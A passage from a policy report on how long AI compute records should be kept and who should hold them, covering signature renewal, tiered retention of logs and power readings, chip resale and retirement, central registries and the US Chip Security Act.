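An inspector who receives one root a day for ten years needs to store only 117 kilobytes. A court or another government may not trust the inspector's copy, so a timestamping service can date and sign each root. If a better computer or a new attack makes it possible to forge the signature without the service's secret key, a cheater could create a false record with an old date.

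The service can prevent this by renewing the signature in time. It bundles the root with the old signature and timestamp, then signs the bundle using a newer method. Anyone who checks the bundle later can see that the old signature existed while it was still secure. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, sets out this procedure.

If the hash function becomes unsafe, the operator also has to rehash the surviving files with a new one. It can't rehash deleted files, so an inspector should be suspicious if one reappears after the old function has been broken.

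The need for quantum-resistant signatures has become more urgent. US officials urged a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about methods now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). An operator keeping an archive from 2027 to 2037 should therefore use quantum-resistant signatures from the start, and an operator with older archives should renew the signatures on them now rather than wait for a forgery.

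The replacement methods may also weaken over time. In late November, a panel of cryptographers assessed a new attack on lattice problems, the kind of mathematics behind the main US quantum-resistant standards. The panel found that the attack did not break the standards and advised continuing the move to them, though it expected the attack to improve. As a precaution, an archive could add a second signature based on different mathematics.

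Renewing encryption does not protect copies that have already been stolen. If a thief copies an encrypted archive today and the encryption is broken in 2032, the thief can read that copy, even if the operator has since re-encrypted its own. This is another reason to delete the most sensitive details early.

### An example with four tiers

The periods in this example start when a job ends. An alarm or a preservation order would stop the deletion of the records it concerns.

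| Tier | Content | Period | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw detail | All weight copies; twenty readings a second from each chip; current recordings, if any | 90 days, or until the tests are finished | Operator | Largest and most revealing |
| Sampled detail | 1% of weight copies; random full days of chip readings; training transcripts | 3 years | Operator; developer for transcripts | Lets inspectors re-run parts of the training |
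| Accounts | Allocation and billing records; utilization and FLOP totals; test results; reference recordings; building power at 20 readings a second | 10 years | Operator, with the developer keeping its own totals | Small, and useful in slow investigations |
| Fingerprints | Hashes, roots, timestamps and a list of deletions | No fixed end | Inspector or independent archive | Tiny, and reveal almost nothing |

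Three of the six known detection lags in export-control and sanctions cases were shorter than three years, and all six were shorter than ten. As in finance, the operator could keep each record easily accessible for its first two years and then archive it.

Storing ninety days of weight copies would require about €640,000 of drives. Recording every chip's current at Kimpson's rate for the same period would add €5.5 million. An operator with such sensors might therefore analyze the current as it arrives and store only alarms and random samples.

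Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips in one building for 90 days. It either declares the training but reports less compute than it used, or declares the work as inference. The violation is discovered one, four or eight years after the job ends.

| Discovered after | Under-reported compute | Training declared as inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | The inspector recalculates the total and re-runs parts of the training | About 900 weight copies can expose the training, along with chip readings from random days |
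| 4 years | The inspector can still recalculate the total, but may be unable to re-run anything | Building power may show a training rhythm, and saved test results may support it |
| 8 years | As after four years, with renewed signatures if needed | As after four years, perhaps with better detection software |

The full-resolution power readings matter most in the later years. If the operator had kept only hourly averages, an inspector in year four would know that the 10,000 chips had been busy, and could estimate that they did 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% utilization. But without an earlier alarm, the inspector would have little evidence that the work was training. Ten years of these readings from one meter take up 50 GB, less than a euro's worth of storage.

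The meter must not cover too many other chips, though. In the simulations, the software detected every run that used at least 20% of the AI power behind the meter, but the researchers tested no smaller share. If the company's 10,000 chips were among 100,000 behind a single meter, they might use only about 10% of that power. Putting a separate meter on each building of 10,000 chips would solve this, and storing ten years of readings from all ten meters would cost about €9.

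A run split into small pieces across many sites would be harder to detect. Each piece might use too little power to show a rhythm, and the sampling might keep none of its weight copies. After three years, an inspector would have to add up the pieces mainly from the allocation logs of all those sites.

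## Who should keep a chip's records after it is resold or retired?

Each operator should keep the usage logs from its own time with a chip. A short record of the chip's owners and total use should pass to every buyer, with a copy in a central registry. AI chips often outlast their first owner's need for them, so one company's logs may not cover a chip's whole life.

### How long AI chips stay in use

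A chip design can train the largest models for about four years. Epoch AI measured the time from a design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by compute. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100 from 2017, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Developers used some designs for smaller but still notable models up to 6.5 years after release. Epoch AI left out designs that developers had used within the previous few months, so the figures could rise as newer chips age.

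Chips can work for much longer than that. Microsoft retired its cloud machines with Nvidia K80 chips in 2023, almost nine years after the K80's launch. In November 2025, Amin Vahdat, a Google executive, said the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully used.

Failure rates are harder to estimate. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded about 220 interruptions in 54 days that it traced to faulty GPUs or their memory, or about nine a year for every 100 chips. At that rate, even if every fault permanently disabled a chip, 57% of the chips would still work after six years. Many such faults can be repaired, so the true share is probably higher.

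A chip's accounting life, the period over which a company spreads its cost, is a poor guide to when the chip stops running. Two large companies changed the accounting life of their servers in opposite directions in January 2025. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes Amazon's decision to shorten it from six years to five for some servers, because AI technology was developing faster. Meta lengthened it to 5.5 years for most of its servers, according to Behind the Balance Sheet.

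Investors disagree about how long chips stay profitable. Fortune (2026) reports the argument that chips' economic life is much shorter than the five or six years used in company accounts, while SiliconANGLE (2025) argues that critics underestimate that life. The rental company CoreWeave said in late 2025 that its A100s, a 2020 design, were fully booked, and that it had re-rented a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, but other companies could check the claim against market prices.

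If chips had a short economic life, it would matter more who keeps their records. An owner that can no longer earn back a chip's purchase price can still sell it cheaply to someone who can run it at a profit. The buyer gets the same computing power the seller had, even if the chip is six years old.

### Why a period counted from first sale runs out

Suppose a rule requires owners to keep records about a chip for five years from its first sale, in January 2027. The first owner sells the chip in January 2031, and the second uses it in a forbidden training run in July 2032. The retention period ended six months before the run began, so the second owner never had to keep a record of it.

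Starting the retention period when each usage record is created fixes this problem for logs, but not for sales records. An inspector who finds the chip in 2034 may know its serial number but not who has owned it. US export rules restart the retention period after a known retransfer, which helps only if the exporter learns of the resale.

The first owner's logs can't fill the gap either, because they stop on the day of the sale. A counter on each chip that records total operations and never resets would help. If an H100 is sold after three years at 50% utilization, its counter reads about 4.7 × 10²² FLOP. If it reads 7.8 × 10²² FLOP when the second owner resells it, that owner did 3.1 × 10²² FLOP with it. For 5,000 such chips, the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the second owner's allocation logs should account for all of it.

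### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

US rules for three kinds of long-lived equipment handle a change of owner differently.

| Equipment | What the rules preserve | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Total hours, condition of parts with a fixed life, inspection status | The current owner, who passes it to the buyer | As long as the aircraft is in use |
| Cars | Mileage at each sale | The title carries it; dealers also keep copies | Dealers: 5 years |
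| Tracked medical devices | Where each device is, or which patient has it | Mainly the manufacturer | The device's useful life |

Aircraft owners may discard routine maintenance records after a year, or once the work is repeated or superseded. They must keep the running totals and hand them over with the aircraft. Any routine records they still have also go to the buyer, who may let the seller store them but is still responsible for showing them to inspectors.

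The aviation rules also require separate totals for the airframe, each engine and each propeller, because owners swap engines between aircraft. Anyone who removes a part with a fixed life from an aircraft and later sells it must pass on the part's tag or record, unless they first damage the part beyond repair. Compute records should likewise follow each chip rather than each server, since a dealer can break up an eight-GPU server and sell the GPUs to eight buyers.

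A car's seller must write down the odometer reading and state whether it is the true mileage. This duty lasts 20 years for cars from model year 2011 onward and ten years for older cars. Regulators extended it partly because cars were staying on the road longer, and a fixed period for AI chip records might also need to be extended.

Chip sellers may falsify usage readings, as some car sellers do with odometers. The US road safety agency estimates that more than 450,000 cars a year are sold with false odometer readings. A less-used chip would probably also sell for more, so even a developer with no training run to hide could have a reason to turn back the chip's counter. The chip should therefore sign the reading with its own secret key.

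Medical device makers must generally keep quality records for the device's lifetime, as the maker defines it, and for at least two years after release. Like the swap rule in finance, this ties retention to the life of what the records describe. But a device may keep working longer than its maker estimated. A separate tracking rule for certain devices, including pacemakers, bases retention on how long the device is actually in use. A manufacturer can retire a pacemaker's tracking record once it learns that the device has been removed or the patient has died.

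That approach would be harder to apply to chips. A pacemaker normally stays in one patient, whose doctors know when they remove it, whereas a chip can sit in a warehouse for a year and then be used again.

### What the buyer should receive

A transfer record for a chip needs only a few entries:

- its serial number and the public key that identifies it
- its previous owners and the dates of each sale
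- the signed counter reading at each sale
- a hash covering the seller's detailed logs
- the name of whoever holds those logs, and the date they may be deleted.

The last two entries let an inspector find the seller's logs and check that nobody has changed them. The buyer doesn't need the logs themselves, which could reveal the seller's customers, the size of their projects and the timing of unreleased models. Weight copies and training transcripts should stay with the seller or developer for the same reason.

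Even hashes can reveal how the seller used a chip. A buyer who has the weights from a snapshot, perhaps because the developer published them, could compute the matching hash and confirm that the seller trained the model on that chip. The seller can avoid this by passing on a single hash for the whole archive, with a random number mixed in.

Counter readings are somewhat sensitive too. A buyer of 10,000 chips from one developer could add up the readings to estimate how much computation the developer had done on those chips. By then the information is usually several years old, and the buyer has a fair reason to want it, because it indicates how worn the chips are.

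### Three places to keep the records

A regulator could leave the records with each operator, make them travel with the chip, or collect them in a central registry.

| Event | Each operator keeps its own | Records travel with the chip | Central registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | Logs survive, but an inspector may not know whom to ask | Buyer has the history but could lose or alter it | Seller and buyer both report, so their accounts can be compared |
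| Bankruptcy | Logs may disappear with the company | History goes to whoever buys the chip | Ownership history survives; usage logs need a new home |
| Sale abroad | Seller's logs stay within reach; the buyer's may not | History leaves the country | Entries may stop at the border |
| Scrapped chip | Logs survive | History may be destroyed with the chip | Registry marks the serial number as retired |

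The biggest weakness of leaving all records with operators is that operators can go bankrupt. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s in 2023. When such a borrower fails, its lender can take the chips without having run them, and nobody may want to pay to store the old logs. In the US, a bankruptcy trustee can abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. The medical tracking rule requires a company that closes permanently to give the regulator a complete set of its tracking records. A compute rule could require the same for allocation logs.

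Sales abroad are difficult under every option. Avellar and Grunewald explain that US export rules bind foreign resellers, but following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. Nvidia and server makers are generally not responsible for later resales unless they know the buyer plans to divert the chips. The many small firms in the reseller network might also close or lose their files. The seller should at least report the foreign buyer and the last counter reading before the chip leaves.

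A central registry would be technically simple. At 200 bytes per event and ten events per chip, the histories of 100 million chips would take up about 200 GB. The registry would also be an attractive target for spies, since it would show which companies and countries own the most computing power. Adding usage logs to it would make a leak much worse, so those logs should stay with operators.

The three options work best together. The operator's log shows what the chip did, the buyer and inspector can use the transfer record to find that log, and the registry preserves the ownership history if either company disappears. The registry also makes it harder for a seller and buyer to collude to alter a chip's history, because it already holds the readings from earlier sales.

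### Before a chip is reset or scrapped

Today's chips store little of their own history. Cutting an Nvidia GPU's power clears its working memory, including any model weights. Reloading the driver resets its energy counter. A small permanent memory holds the serial number and a record of some memory errors, but it doesn't record which jobs the chip ran.

A future chip with a protected log would need rules for resets. A seller has good reason to wipe a chip before selling it. The wipe should remove customers' data but leave the total count, and it should add an entry to the log showing when it happened.

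When a chip is scrapped, its secret key should be destroyed. According to Scher and Thiergart, the key is the main weak point in schemes that let a chip prove its location, because anyone who extracts it can pretend to be that chip somewhere else. Signatures the chip has already made can still be checked, because that requires only the public key. But if an operator encrypted its saved logs with a secret that exists only on the chip, destroying the chip makes those logs permanently unreadable.

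An operator retiring a chip should do the following:

1. Copy out the log and the final counter reading, both signed by the chip.
2. Save the chip's public key and the manufacturer's certificate for it.
3. Decrypt anything locked with the chip's own key, and encrypt it again with a key the archive controls.
4. Test that the copies open and that the signatures are valid.
5. Report the serial number to the registry as retired.
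6. Destroy the chip and its labels, with a witness or a recording.

The labels matter because the alleged Super Micro scheme used non-working servers to stand in for real ones, and a non-working server with its original label would be even more convincing. After a chip is retired, any new message signed with its key should trigger an alert at the registry.

A chip that fails suddenly may be unable to sign anything. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposed safeguard that could cause the same problem, an enclosure that destroys the chip, and possibly its log, if someone tampers with it. Copying the log out every day would limit the loss to one day of records. An inspector could also compare failure rates across operators. An operator that lost 30% of its chips in a year, all of them unreadable, would need to explain why.

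### Chip-tracking bills in Congress

The US may soon require some of this tracking for exported chips. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott approved adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve and that the text could appear within days. Neither chamber had passed the final package by December 4. One advocate gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

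The version offered to the House in June, published by the House Rules Committee, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent to or transferred within a foreign country. The department could accept on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that all chips are accounted for, or signals that reveal a chip's approximate location. Companies that choose the second option would have to keep control of the chips' repair and disposal. The text doesn't direct the department to require kill switches or hardware changes, and it excludes chips in the US.

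The department "may" also keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user, and make sellers supply the information. This provision comes closest to a central registry, but it is optional, sets no retention period, and mentions only the *current* end-user. If officials overwrite the old entry after every resale, they will lose the chain of ownership.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be mandatory because it could help verify a future treaty. Rehman also objects that the bill's inspections are "periodic" rather than random, which would give owners time to move chips. The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March required companies to tell BIS when they could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, but the June version made that duty optional too.

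The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia has since announced its own requirement that companies outside the US specializing in AI chip rental use its Fleet Intelligence software, which until now was voluntary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool covers about 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to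 detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not that it has been sold to another company across town.
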